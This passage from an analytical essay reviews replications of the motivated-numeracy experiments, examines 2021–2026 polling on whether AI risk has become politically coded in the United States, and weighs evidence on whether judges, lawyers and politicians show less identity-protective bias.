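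This result counts against motivated numeracy, but it does not support the science comprehension thesis either. More numerate people interpreted the data more accurately, as that thesis predicts, but the gap in accuracy between congenial and uncongenial cases did not shrink as numeracy rose. A weaker form of the identity-protection thesis, in which everyone is biased to a similar degree, fits the results better than either.

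The study meets Kahan and Peters's objection about samples. It had more than twice as many participants as the original, and the sample was arguably more representative, since YouGov matches a panel of volunteers to the population. The size advantage is even larger for the question that matters, because all 2,355 participants saw a political table, compared with about half of Kahan's 1,111.

That holds only for the five disputes combined. About 470 people saw the table on gun control, slightly fewer than in the original. The less numerate half showed a 19-point bias towards congenial results, and the more numerate half a bias of only 2 points. This is the reverse of Kahan's finding and what the science comprehension thesis predicts, though chance would produce an interaction this strong about 9% of the time. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original, and it was not statistically significant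 either. Researchers who examine five topics separately have a 41% chance of finding, by luck alone, at least one result with odds of less than one in ten, so neither exception deserves much weight.

In the replication, participants stated their position on the issue before they saw the table, and the outcome in the gun version was gun deaths, whereas Kahan and colleagues had used crime. A defender of the original could also argue that American politics had changed in nine years. None of these differences obviously explains the result. Asking people for their opinion first should, if anything, remind them which side they are on. The replication paper also has misprints in its confidence intervals, one of which does not contain its own estimate, so it is hard to tell from the text exactly how large an interaction the study could have missed.

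Stagnaro and colleagues also checked whether prior beliefs could explain the bias. People were 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer matched what they already believed about the policy. Adjusting for this reduced the effect of political side only from 9.3 points to 8.1. The effect of prior beliefs did not grow with numeracy, although Tappin, Pennycook and Rand had found in 2021 that it grew fairly consistently with skill.

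### How well the bias itself holds up

Other teams have mostly found a similar bias. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, used a table showing whether Covid-19 cases rose or fell in cities that required masks. They ran the study in May 2021, when Republican governors were lifting mask rules and many Democrats were defending them. Among the 1,016 participants who were offered no money for a correct answer, accuracy rose by 4.4 to 4.8 percentage points with each step on a scale of how congenial the figures were to their politics. For someone one step from the political centre, a congenial table and an uncongenial one are two steps apart on this scale, a difference in accuracy of about 9 or 10 points.

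That is close to the 9.3 points in the probability sample and far below the 25 to 45 points in the original experiment. The bias is therefore probably real but modest. Out of 100 people, about nine more will read the table correctly if they like what it shows.

The bias also appears outside the United States. Connor and colleagues tested 746 people, most of them British, and classified them by Kahan's worldview scales instead of party and ideology. Some participants saw the skin-cream table, and the others saw one about whether a stricter entry policy for immigrants reduced radicalization. Egalitarian and communitarian participants generally read the tables better than others, but lost this advantage when the figures showed that the strict policy worked. The statistical evidence is moderate, since chance would produce such a pattern 3% of the time on one worldview scale and 4% on the other.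 In a Swedish experiment, people with a global outlook did better with figures showing that immigration lowered crime, and people with a national outlook did better with figures showing that it raised crime.

The clearest exception is *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), which tested 1,500 Americans in the last days of October 2020, just before the presidential election. Each participant read one table about skin cream and one about Covid-19. Four of the Covid topics were politically disputed: lockdowns, masks, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted. The researchers expected Republicans and Democrats to favour opposite answers, but the two parties did about equally well on every table.

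Participants' expectations affected their answers far more than their party did. A fifth Covid topic, which the researchers chose because it was not political, was whether a dry cough is more common with Covid-19 than with seasonal flu. When the figures showed that it was, 84% of participants answered correctly, but only 9% did when the same numbers showed the opposite. Most participants apparently answered from what they had heard about the disease.

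Maguire and colleagues conclude that the partisan divide over Covid-19 comes more from a lack of reasoning than from politically motivated reasoning. Their data fit that interpretation but also suggest that many participants barely used the table. Numeracy did not detectably affect accuracy on the disputed Covid topics, although it improved accuracy in most other experiments of this kind. If people do not work through the figures, an experiment can reveal little about whether they do so selectively. It is also unclear which answer on vaccines each party's supporters would have found congenial. The researchers expected Democrats to be more suspicious than Republicans, partly because Kamala Harris had voiced doubts about a vaccine released by the Trump administration. Party positions on masks and lockdowns were clear, so the absence of bias on those topics remains a real exception.

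### How badly the claim about skill does

The clearest successful replication from outside Kahan's group is Nurse and Grant's *I'll See It When I Believe It* (2019), which gave 504 Australian adults figures about climate change and found that highly numerate people interpreted them in line with their attitudes. This extends the effect to a new country and a new topic. But the study had fewer than half as many participants as the original, so with the same design, the margin of error on the effect of numeracy would be about one and a half times as wide.

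Connor and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Europe and did not find it. Partisan bias was no larger among numerate participants on either worldview scale, and the results were far from statistically significant. However, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. They had planned for 1,600 participants but could afford fewer than half that. The average participant solved 5.4 of the seven numeracy problems, so the test barely separated good reasoners from very good ones. Everyone also spent ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the table, which may have changed how they approached it.

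Their summary shows how easily the two parts of the claim are confused. They report reproducing "the motivated numeracy effect" but finding no greater polarization among highly numerate people. Kahan uses the term for that greater polarization, whereas they reproduced the bias towards congenial results. They also count Khanna and Sood (2018) as a successful replication, although Chung and colleagues point out that Khanna and Sood did not examine how numeracy interacts with ideology. Counts of successful and failed replications can therefore mix studies that tested different questions.

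Chung and colleagues also discuss a 2020 American experiment whose results contradict Kahan's. In it, 1,202 online workers each read six tables: two with a right answer that suited liberals, two with one that suited conservatives, and two with no political content. The researchers made the arithmetic easy for some participants and hard for others. More numerate people did better on every kind of table, and the bias toward answers that suited people's politics was about the same at every level of numeracy and difficulty.

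The researchers in this experiment chose their numbers less carefully than those in the original, so people could always find the right answer by comparing the two figures in the top row, without doing any arithmetic. Kahan's explanation applies to cases where the easy answer is wrong, so the experiment barely tests it. It does show that partisans misread tables even when the right answer is easy to find, which is hard to explain if difficult arithmetic causes the bias.

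Emil Persson and colleagues recorded their plans in advance for another replication, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), but researchers disagree about how to classify its result. Stagnaro and colleagues list it as mixed. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre place the study among those that did not find the effect, and so do Maguire and colleagues, whose paper Persson co-wrote. At best, the replication partly supports the claim.

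Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent team that had replicated the effect of skill before their own study, six that had failed to, and three that had found mixed results. This count is a crude guide because it gives a failure with 66 students as much weight as one with 1,500 adults. The larger studies are more informative, and the largest one since then had similar results. *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence* (McKenna and Dunning, 2024) reports three studies of gun-control figures with 2,799 participants in total. In the two that tested for bias, people were more accurate when the figures suited their politics, and this bias was unrelated to their numeracy.

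| Study | Participants | Topic | Bias towards congenial results | Bias grows with numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 Americans | Gun ban | Yes | Yes |
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 | Repeat of the original | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse and Grant | 504 Australians | Climate change | Yes | Yes |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 Europeans, mostly British | Immigration | Yes | No |
| Maguire and colleagues | 1,500 Americans | Covid-19 | No | No |
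| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 Americans | Five disputes | Yes | No |
| McKenna and Dunning | 2,799 in three studies | Gun control | Yes | No |

Two of the three successes come from Kahan and his collaborators. They may have followed the original procedure most closely, so this is no reason to suspect anything improper. But since other teams have rarely found the effect, even with better samples, it is either much smaller than 20 points or depends on conditions that nobody has identified.

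### Right answers for wrong reasons

Skill may not increase the bias because people can reject an unwelcome first impression without doing the correct calculation. Kahan assumes that they have to do the calculation, and that only numerate people can. McKenna and Dunning checked this assumption by looking at the reasons behind people's answers. Participants reached the right conclusion more often when it was congenial, but they were no more likely to have found a valid statistical argument for it.

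The original table shows how this can happen. An opponent of gun control might see that crime fell in 223 cities with a ban and rose in 75, while it fell in 107 cities without a ban and rose in 21. The ban seems to work, which she does not want to believe, so she looks for a flaw and notices that crime rose in 75 cities with a ban and in only 21 without one. She concludes that the ban raises crime, which is what the figures show. But her reasoning is as bad as either of the usual shortcuts, because it ignores that more than twice as many cities had a ban as did not. Numerate people have no special advantage here, because this reasoning only requires seeing that 75 is more than 21.

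McKenna and Dunning call this "expressive rationalization", meaning that people look for a convenient reason, valid or not, for the conclusion they prefer. It is also an answer to Kahan and colleagues' argument that partisans must have worked through the figures. Partisans may have looked closely enough to find a helpful pair of numbers without doing the calculation.

Participants may also have understood the table and given their side's answer anyway. McKenna and Dunning tested this in their third study by following people's reasons across several scenarios. The reasons, sound or not, had some influence from one scenario to another, which should not happen if people were simply stating their preferred conclusion whatever the figures showed.

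Paying for correct answers is another way to find out. Khanna and Sood gave participants numerical tasks of this kind and announced a reward for accuracy only after participants had received them. Chung and colleagues explain that a reward at that stage tests whether people are holding back an answer they have already worked out. An offer made before people see the figures could also make them read more carefully.

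Payment reduced the bias among some partisans but not others, so at least some people had probably recognized the uncongenial answer and declined to give it. The sample had no participants with low numeracy and only 17% were conservative, so it cannot show whether payment affects skilled and unskilled people differently. Khanna and Sood conclude that people fail to learn uncongenial facts less often than the research literature suggests. But they also found that when people read the figures with less bias, they tended to judge the study with more. Partisans who accepted that the figures contradicted their side then doubted the study's credibility.

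## How a risk becomes politically coded, and how far AI risk has

A factual question is politically coded when people treat a person's answer as a sign of their political or cultural side. In the United States, whether gun bans reduce crime is politically coded, but whether medical X-rays cause cancer is not. Researchers who study motivated numeracy usually pick topics such as gun control because most Americans already know which answer belongs to which side. If a person's opinion about AI reveals nothing about her politics, distorting the evidence about AI would not protect her identity.

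### Three tests of political coding

A gap between the parties in concern about a risk is weak evidence on its own that the risk is politically coded, because the parties' supporters also differ in age, sex, religion and where they live. For example, women tend to be warier of AI than men, and American women are more likely than American men to be Democrats. Democrats would therefore be slightly warier of AI on average even if nobody connected it with politics.

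A gap between political sides is stronger evidence of coding if it grows with knowledge or attention. People cannot use an opinion to show which side they are on until they have learned which opinion their side holds, and those who follow the news learn it first. In Drummond and Fischhoff's data, the gap grew this way for evolution and stem cell research but not for genetically modified food. The pattern can have other causes, such as differing trust in sources, so it is evidence of coding but not proof.

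The most direct test is to tell a random half of participants where a party leader stands and see whether the leader's supporters shift their answers to match. Ordinary polls are less useful because leaders also adopt positions their voters already hold.

Most risks show none of these signs of political coding, so the exceptions need an explanation. Kahan looks for one in how the public first hears about an issue.

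### Two vaccines against similar viruses

Kahan's main example is a pair of vaccines. Hepatitis B and the human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer, hepatitis B in the liver and HPV mostly in the cervix. American health authorities recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991 and later for adolescents. State health officials added it to the vaccinations required for school, mostly without publicity, and parents heard about it from their child's doctor. More than 90% of children received it.

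Regulators first approved the HPV vaccine in 2006, only for girls and young women, and its manufacturer, Merck, lobbied state legislatures to make it compulsory for schoolgirls. Politicians were soon arguing about whether the state should force young girls to have a vaccine against a sexually transmitted disease. Many parents first heard of the vaccine from political news that already presented it as a partisan issue, and for years far fewer children received it than the hepatitis B vaccine.

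Kahan concludes that nothing about the virus or the vaccine made this dispute inevitable. He argues that if Merck had waited for approval for boys too and left the rest to health agencies, parents would have encountered the HPV vaccine the same way they did the earlier one.

An experiment that he and his colleagues published in 2010 supports part of this account. They surveyed about 1,500 Americans on the risks of the HPV vaccine. As in the nanotechnology experiment, balanced arguments left people with opposed worldviews further apart than no arguments. The researchers also attributed the arguments to invented experts. The division grew when each expert took the side participants would expect from someone with his apparent values, and shrank when the experts took the opposite sides.

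The historical comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because it has only two cases, and they differ in more than publicity. Parents may find it easier to accept a vaccine for a newborn than one for an eleven-year-old that makes them think about her future sex life. Cable news was also far more partisan in 2006 than in 1991. Still, the comparison shows that one risk can divide people when a very similar one does not, so we cannot tell from the nature of AI alone whether AI risk will become politically coded.

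### When conservatives were the more worried side

Early research found that conservatives were warier of AI. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, asked 400 American online workers to rate, from 0 to 100, how risky relying on AI would be and how comfortable they would feel about it. Among people of similar age, sex, education and income, a person one standard deviation more socially conservative was 0.19 standard deviations less comfortable with AI in driverless cars, 0.13 less with AI in medical diagnosis and 0.15 less with AI in general.

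Conservatism alone explained only 1% to 4% of the variation in comfort, and gender differences were more consistent than political ones. In further studies, Castelo and Ward found the political difference only for tasks where failure would be serious. They attribute it to temperament, citing research in which conservatives reacted more strongly than liberals to threats and uncertainty.

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) used parts of Kahan's worldview scales instead. It surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students in spring 2021. The students were finishing a master's course in AI, and most already worked in computing. Individualists were more favourable to AI than other people, as they are to most technologies. Egalitarians were also more favourable, although they are usually suspicious of new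 technology. The researchers suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to weaken hierarchies they dislike.

This matters for political coding because it divides people over AI differently than over climate change. Suppose that each standard deviation of individualism or egalitarianism adds 0.1 to a person's support for AI, and consider people one standard deviation from the average on each scale. The effects would cancel out for hierarchical individualists (0.1 − 0.1) and egalitarian communitarians (−0.1 + 0.1), so the groups that fight over climate change would agree about AI. Egalitarian individualists would be at 0.2 and hierarchical communitarians at −0.2. Party is a poor guide to which of these last two groups someone belongs to, so a poll that recorded only party could have missed much of the cultural division over AI.

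O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not compare the four groups directly, so this is only inferred from their separate results. They also measured general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. Together the four values improved predictions considerably, and without them the share of variation explained in support for "careful management" of AI fell from 24% to 9%. Part of this improvement is circular, because one of the statements about technology was that it "has become dangerous and unmanageable", and agreeing with that nearly answers the question about managing AI.

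In the same survey, conservatives were more hesitant than liberals about using AI, except for predicting crime and for autonomous weapons, which they viewed more favourably than liberals did. They were also less keen for the government to regulate AI. So in 2021, neither group was consistently more favourable to AI than the other.

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in the earlier surveys, but the difference had disappeared by June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

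| More concerned than excited | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46% | 51% |
| Republicans | 59% | 50% |
| Gap | 13 points, Republicans more concerned | 1 point |

This is hard to explain by temperament. If conservatives feared AI because they are more sensitive to threats, their concern should have risen as AI grew more powerful, but it fell by 9 points. Castelo and Ward might answer that Pew asked about daily life, while they asked about driving and medicine. Even so, a stable trait cannot easily explain a change this large in two years.

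The average for the two parties fell by only 2 points over the same period, so the national figure barely showed the change. Newer results without a party breakdown therefore call for caution. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that about half of Americans were still more concerned than excited in 2026, which is consistent with no change in either party or with large changes in opposite directions.

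### The gap in 2026, and why its size depends on the question

Most polls since late 2025 have found Democrats more worried about AI than Republicans. In January 2026, Fox News reported that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast, and that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think so. In May, YouGov (2026) found a small difference between the parties on whether AI development was too fast. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a much larger difference on whether the risks of AI were very serious. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults from the same month by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago.

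| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 (Pew) | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| May 2026 (YouGov) | AI development is too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| September 2026 (YouGov) | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| September 2026 (AP-NORC) | AI development is too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Most of the rows come from different questions, so the last column doesn't show that a gap opened from almost nothing to more than 20 points in fifteen months. Someone who is equally concerned and excited about AI in daily life may still think its risks are very serious.

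The partisan gap in a poll also depends on how much worry a "yes" requires, even when the underlying difference between the parties stays the same. Suppose worry about AI follows a bell curve in each party, and the average Democrat is 0.6 standard deviations more worried than the average Republican. If a question requires enough worry that only half the public says yes, 62% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans will do so, a gap of 24 points. If it requires only mild concern, 96% and 88% will say yes, a gap of 8 points.

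Only the two questions about speed are similar enough to compare. Democrats gave almost the same answer in May and September, while Republicans were 14 points less likely to say "too fast" in September. That could be a real change. If each party makes up about two fifths of the AP-NORC sample, the margin of error on its 22-point gap between the parties is 6 to 7 points, so sampling error in that poll alone would not explain the increase from 9 points. But YouGov uses a panel of volunteers and AP-NORC a randomly recruited one, and small differences in wording can also change answers. One pollster would have to ask the same question twice to show that Republicans had changed their minds.

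### The same questions asked twice

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and repeated its questions with 1,320 in June and July. In all, 1,241 people took part both times. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the answers by party.

| Answer | Democrats, spring | Republicans, spring | Gap | Democrats, summer | Republicans, summer | Gap |
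|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will affect the country negatively | 45% | 38% | 7 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| The government has regulated AI too little | 77% | 53% | 24 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Oppose new data centres in own area | 57% | 39% | 18 | 69% | 54% | 15 |

Each of the three gaps was slightly smaller in the summer, but the margin of error on a single gap is about 7 points, so none of them detectably changed.

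Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI, rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans in four months. Opinion on a politically coded issue rarely moves so far in the same direction in both parties, because people on one side tend to resist news that persuades the other. People in both parties seem to have reacted to the same thing, perhaps the prospect of higher electricity bills or a large building nearby.

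Annenberg's summer survey ended in July, two months before the polls that found partisan gaps of more than 20 points on speed and on the seriousness of the risks. The parties may have moved apart in August and September. The later polls predate the midterm elections of November 2026, so they don't measure the campaign's effect on opinion.

### Are voters following their leaders?

President Trump has given Republicans a position to follow on slowing AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that some leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but that Trump opposes it because China might gain an advantage.

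Some evidence suggests that his supporters have listened. The fall in Republican concern between 2023 and 2025 coincided with his return to office. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that Republicans viewed AI more favourably than Americans overall in October 2026. The timing fits Democrats less well. Their concern rose by 20 points between 2021 and 2025, but 15 of those points came by 2023, while a Democrat was president, so opposition to Trump cannot explain most of the rise.

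Many Republicans also disagree with the president. More than half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, although some of them may still oppose a slowdown for fear of China. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), an advocacy group, polled voters three times in 2025 on a proposal to stop states from passing their own AI laws, and found "overwhelming bipartisan opposition". Trump issued an order against state AI laws that December. Advocacy groups can phrase questions to get the answers they want, so these polls are weaker evidence than the independent ones, but the results agree.

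The partisan gap is largest when a question names politicians. In spring 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 election to Trump, would have handled eight issues better than he had. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have on AI regulation. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. About a quarter of all respondents thought the two would have done about the same on AI, a larger share than on any other issue.

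The 65-point partisan gap on the least divisive of eight issues mostly reflects opinions of Harris and Trump. In the same survey, the parties were 24 points apart on whether the government had regulated AI too little, and 7 points apart on whether AI would be bad for the country. Partisanship is strongest in judgments of politicians and weakest in judgments of the technology, and only judgments of the technology are beliefs about risk.

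Trust in regulators shows a similar pattern. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Republicans are unlikely to have studied American AI regulators and found them competent, so these answers probably reflect feelings about who was in charge.

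Neither party has yet made AI its own issue. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes a September New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans had a small advantage. Navigator, a progressive pollster, found a small Democratic advantage in October. When voters cannot tell which party is better on an issue, an opinion about it is a poor signal of party loyalty.

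None of this shows whether Republican voters are following Trump or he is following them. Republicans were probably more worried about China than Democrats were before Trump linked China to AI, and he may have chosen an argument he knew they would like. To find out, researchers would have to tell some Republicans about his position, leave others uninformed, and compare the two groups' estimates of the danger.

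### Does knowledge widen the party gap?

No published American study seems to have tested whether Democrats and Republicans who know more about AI are further apart on it than those who know less. This is the most important missing evidence, because cultural cognition became a puzzle when the partisan gap over climate change turned out to be wider among more knowledgeable people.

In February 2020, researchers surveyed 502 adults in Taiwan about AI. They measured political ideology through opinions on eight referendum topics, such as same-sex marriage and the death penalty. They also asked people how much they thought they knew about AI and gave them a sixteen-point quiz on it. The average score was 8.4. Liberals saw less risk in AI than conservatives did, but ideology had no clear relation to how much benefit people saw. Science news and knowledge predicted these views better than ideology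 did. People who thought they knew a lot saw less risk, and those who scored well on the quiz saw more benefit.

These results do not answer the question, because the researchers estimated the effects of ideology and knowledge separately. They did not test whether ideology mattered more among knowledgeable respondents, which would require an interaction like the one in the dam example. Their respondents were also unusually well educated, with more than a third holding a postgraduate degree.

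One question on the quiz asked what AI can do at present, and respondents lost a point if they ticked "take over the world". Marking that answer wrong was fair in 2020. But a person who fears losing control of AI is more likely to tick it than someone who thinks the idea absurd, so the quiz measures opinion about risk as well as knowledge. Kahan found the same fault in the standard survey question on evolution. The answers to a quiz about AI also go out of date, since a statement about what AI cannot do may become false within a year.

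Survey data offer indirect evidence that AI is less politically coded than climate science in the United States. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* draws on a national panel of adults from 2023 to 2025. People thought worse of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed that AI research was having unintended consequences. But political ideology and choice of media predicted views of climate science substantially better than views of AI science. Ideology was also a weaker predictor of support for government funding of AI research. If partisan news had already shaped its audience's views of AI, media habits should have been a stronger predictor.

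The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) similarly described AI as "not a polarized issue" after surveying 2,519 adults in October 2025. Nearly half of respondents considered AI very or extremely risky for society. Respondents' trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind did differ by party. That difference could matter later, because AI specialists disagree about the danger and people will have to choose which specialists to believe.

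In Annenberg's figures for the summer of 2026, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. That gap is 25 points, while the gap between the parties is 5, which suggests that how much people use AI predicts their view of it better than their party does. The larger gap does not show that using AI reassures people, because those who like AI are more likely to use it.

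The same survey records how much each person has heard about AI, so researchers with access to the individual answers could check whether the party gap is wider among those who have heard a great deal. But the sample is smaller than the 2012 climate survey's, which was barely large enough to detect the interaction in that survey, so this check would detect only a strong effect.

### Extinction, jobs, data centres and China

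"AI risk" covers many dangers, which need not all be politically coded in the same way. Annenberg asked about AI's effects in thirteen areas over the next ten years, and the gap between the parties varied a good deal by area.

| Expect AI to have a negative effect on | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| The economy | 45% | 30% | 15 |
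| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Competition with China | 47% | 40% | 7 |
| Medical research | 17% | 13% | 4 |

The widest of these gaps is over the environment, which divided the parties long before AI data centres existed. AP-NORC also found that Democrats and Republicans disagree about whether the government should prioritise limiting AI's environmental harm. People seem to be extending their existing disagreement about the environment to AI. Opposition to a data centre nearby is more widely shared, probably because someone who doubts climate change may still dislike noise or a higher electricity bill.

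Jobs may be becoming a partisan issue, like the environment. Annenberg found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, who asked about 6,000 Americans and Canadians how they expected AI to affect prices, product quality and work. A statistical analysis sorted respondents into four groups by their pattern of answers. People who expected AI to help workers favoured retraining and education, while those who expected it to replace workers favoured limits on its use. These beliefs correlated with existing party preferences.

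Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit the division. That is plausible, but their evidence is about how opinions on AI line up with political leanings, which can happen without any signal from leaders. For example, people who already distrust employers will expect them to use AI to cut staff, and such people are more common on the left.

Catastrophic AI risk is the hardest case to judge, because pollsters seldom publish results by party for questions about it. Annenberg's thirteen areas don't include extinction or loss of control. YouGov's 24-point gap comes from a question about the risks of AI in general, which respondents might take to mean unemployment or pollution.

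The best evidence by party comes from an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. High agreement can hide a difference between the parties, but probably does not hide a large one here, because in the bell-curve example a question with 80% agreement would still produce a gap of about 16 points. A weaker explanation for the similar shares is that the question is too easy. Hardly anyone favours losing control of AI, and a person can call control important without believing there is much danger of losing it.

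Two other polls from September 2026 asked more directly about extinction. In one, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. These totals limit how far the parties could have differed. If Republicans were two fifths of the sample and everyone who did not support the standards was a Republican, 65% of Republicans would still have supported them. Support for standards must therefore have been a majority view in both parties. By the same calculation, as few as about a third of Republicans could have been concerned about extinction, so the parties may have differed widely on that question.

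Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split over whether slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries would be acceptable to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid progress that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China (Balara, 2025). Majorities in every group chose caution, but Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose speed.

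So the clearest disagreement connected with catastrophic risk is about what to give up to reduce it. That is partly a dispute over values, and people can have it while agreeing about the danger. But the geoengineering experiment suggests that disliking a remedy can also affect how people judge the evidence of a danger, and dislike of a proposed slowdown could affect beliefs about AI in the same way. Someone who first hears of extinction as a reason to let China catch up will encounter the idea already associated with a political side, much as many parents encountered the HPV vaccine.

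## Whether expertise protects against identity-protective reasoning

AI specialists disagree about catastrophic risk, so it matters whether their estimates reflect what they know or which side they are on. The studies of numeracy cannot settle this, because "expertise" can mean general reasoning ability, political knowledge, or years of training in one field, and a person can have any one of these without the others. A numerate dentist has no special knowledge of gun laws, and a criminologist who has studied them for twenty years may pay little attention to party politics.

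The experiments on reasoning and bias described so far mostly concern general reasoning skill. Even if such skill does not reduce bias, professional training might, because it teaches people what to look for in a particular kind of problem.

### Judges, lawyers and law students

The best evidence that training helps comes from *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016). The researchers gave two legal problems to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public, and asked everyone to decide them as a judge would.

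One problem involved a law against leaving junk or debris in a wildlife reserve. The defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people entering the country illegally, and the other half read that they were construction workers building a fence to keep such people out. The defendants' identity had no bearing on whether the containers were junk, but the researchers expected hierarchical individualists to be harder on the aid workers and egalitarian communitarians to be harder on the fence builders. Members of the public ruled as expected. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% ruled against the aid workers and 41% against the builders. Among egalitarian communitarians, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the builders.

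The other problem was designed to divide hierarchical communitarians from egalitarian individualists, who disagree about abortion. A police officer had warned a family-planning centre that a job applicant was on the other side of the abortion dispute. He said he had not known that the law forbade this, and participants had to decide whether his ignorance was a defence. In one version the centre gave women information about abortion services, and in the other it counselled them on alternatives.

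The researchers estimated how much more likely people were to find that someone had broken the law when that ruling suited their worldview.

| Group | Average bias over both problems (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

The judges leaned slightly against their own worldviews, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Judges and lawyers divided along the usual lines over climate change and marijuana legalization, so the judges were not unusually detached people.

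Kahan and colleagues attribute the result to professional judgment, which they describe as a trained ability to recognize patterns. A strong chess player sees at a glance which positions are promising, and an experienced doctor starts from a few plausible diagnoses. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called the lawyer's version of this ability "situation sense". A judge who reads about the police officer recognizes a familiar question about ignorance of the law and pays little attention to which centre the officer helped. On this account, the ability works only on the kind of problem a person has trained for, so it does not help a judge reason about climate change. Law students should therefore show less bias than the public but more than lawyers. Their average fits this pattern, but the margin of error is wide enough to include both no bias and as much bias as the public showed.

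Better general reasoning is an unlikely explanation. In another study, state judges averaged 1.23 out of 3 on the cognitive reflection test, compared with about 0.65 for the general population. If motivated numeracy were right, better reasoning should have made the judges more biased than the public. The replications suggest that it does not have this effect, in which case legal training had less bias to counteract than Kahan and colleagues supposed.

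A bias of up to 7 points among judges and 16 among lawyers would still fall within the margins of error. The problems may also have been easy for anyone with legal training. In the two groups that disagree about abortion, between 82% and 95% of lawyers ruled against the police officer, whichever centre he had helped, so any political difference in their answers could only be small.

Training seems to help less when the profession has no standard answer. Kahan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which judges' rulings followed their politics on whether the death penalty is constitutional, but not on whether to admit evidence about its effects. They argue that the constitutional question properly involves values, so dividing politically over it is not bias. That defence is fair, but it also means that legal training did not bring the judges to agree on the harder question.

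### Politicians

Politicians know far more about politics than most people and handle policy information as part of their job. In November 2014, researchers invited all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark to take part in experiments modelled on the gun-control study, and 954 responded. Danish councils run schools and maintain roads, and they often have to decide whether a private firm should provide a service instead, a question that has long divided left and right.

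Some councillors saw figures on parent satisfaction at two schools, labelled A and B, and had to work out which had the higher rate. The rates were 84% and 75%. About three quarters chose the right school, regardless of their opinion of private provision. Other councillors saw the same numbers for a public and a private school, and a parallel experiment used road maintenance. An estimated 84% to 98% of councillors found the right answer when it suited their views most closely, compared with 38% to 61% when it conflicted with them most. A sample of Danish citizens showed a bias of similar size.

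Giving councillors more evidence did not bring their answers closer together. In a further experiment, they compared public and private rehabilitation services using figures for one, three or five types of injury, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap in accuracy between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 points with one set of figures to 50 with five, mostly because supporters became more accurate. Opponents changed little. The pattern was similar when the public provider was better, but chance could easily have produced it.

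Researchers also tested whether people read figures more fairly if they know they will have to defend their conclusion to someone who disagrees. This time, 889 councillors and 2,109 citizens compared elderly care providers.

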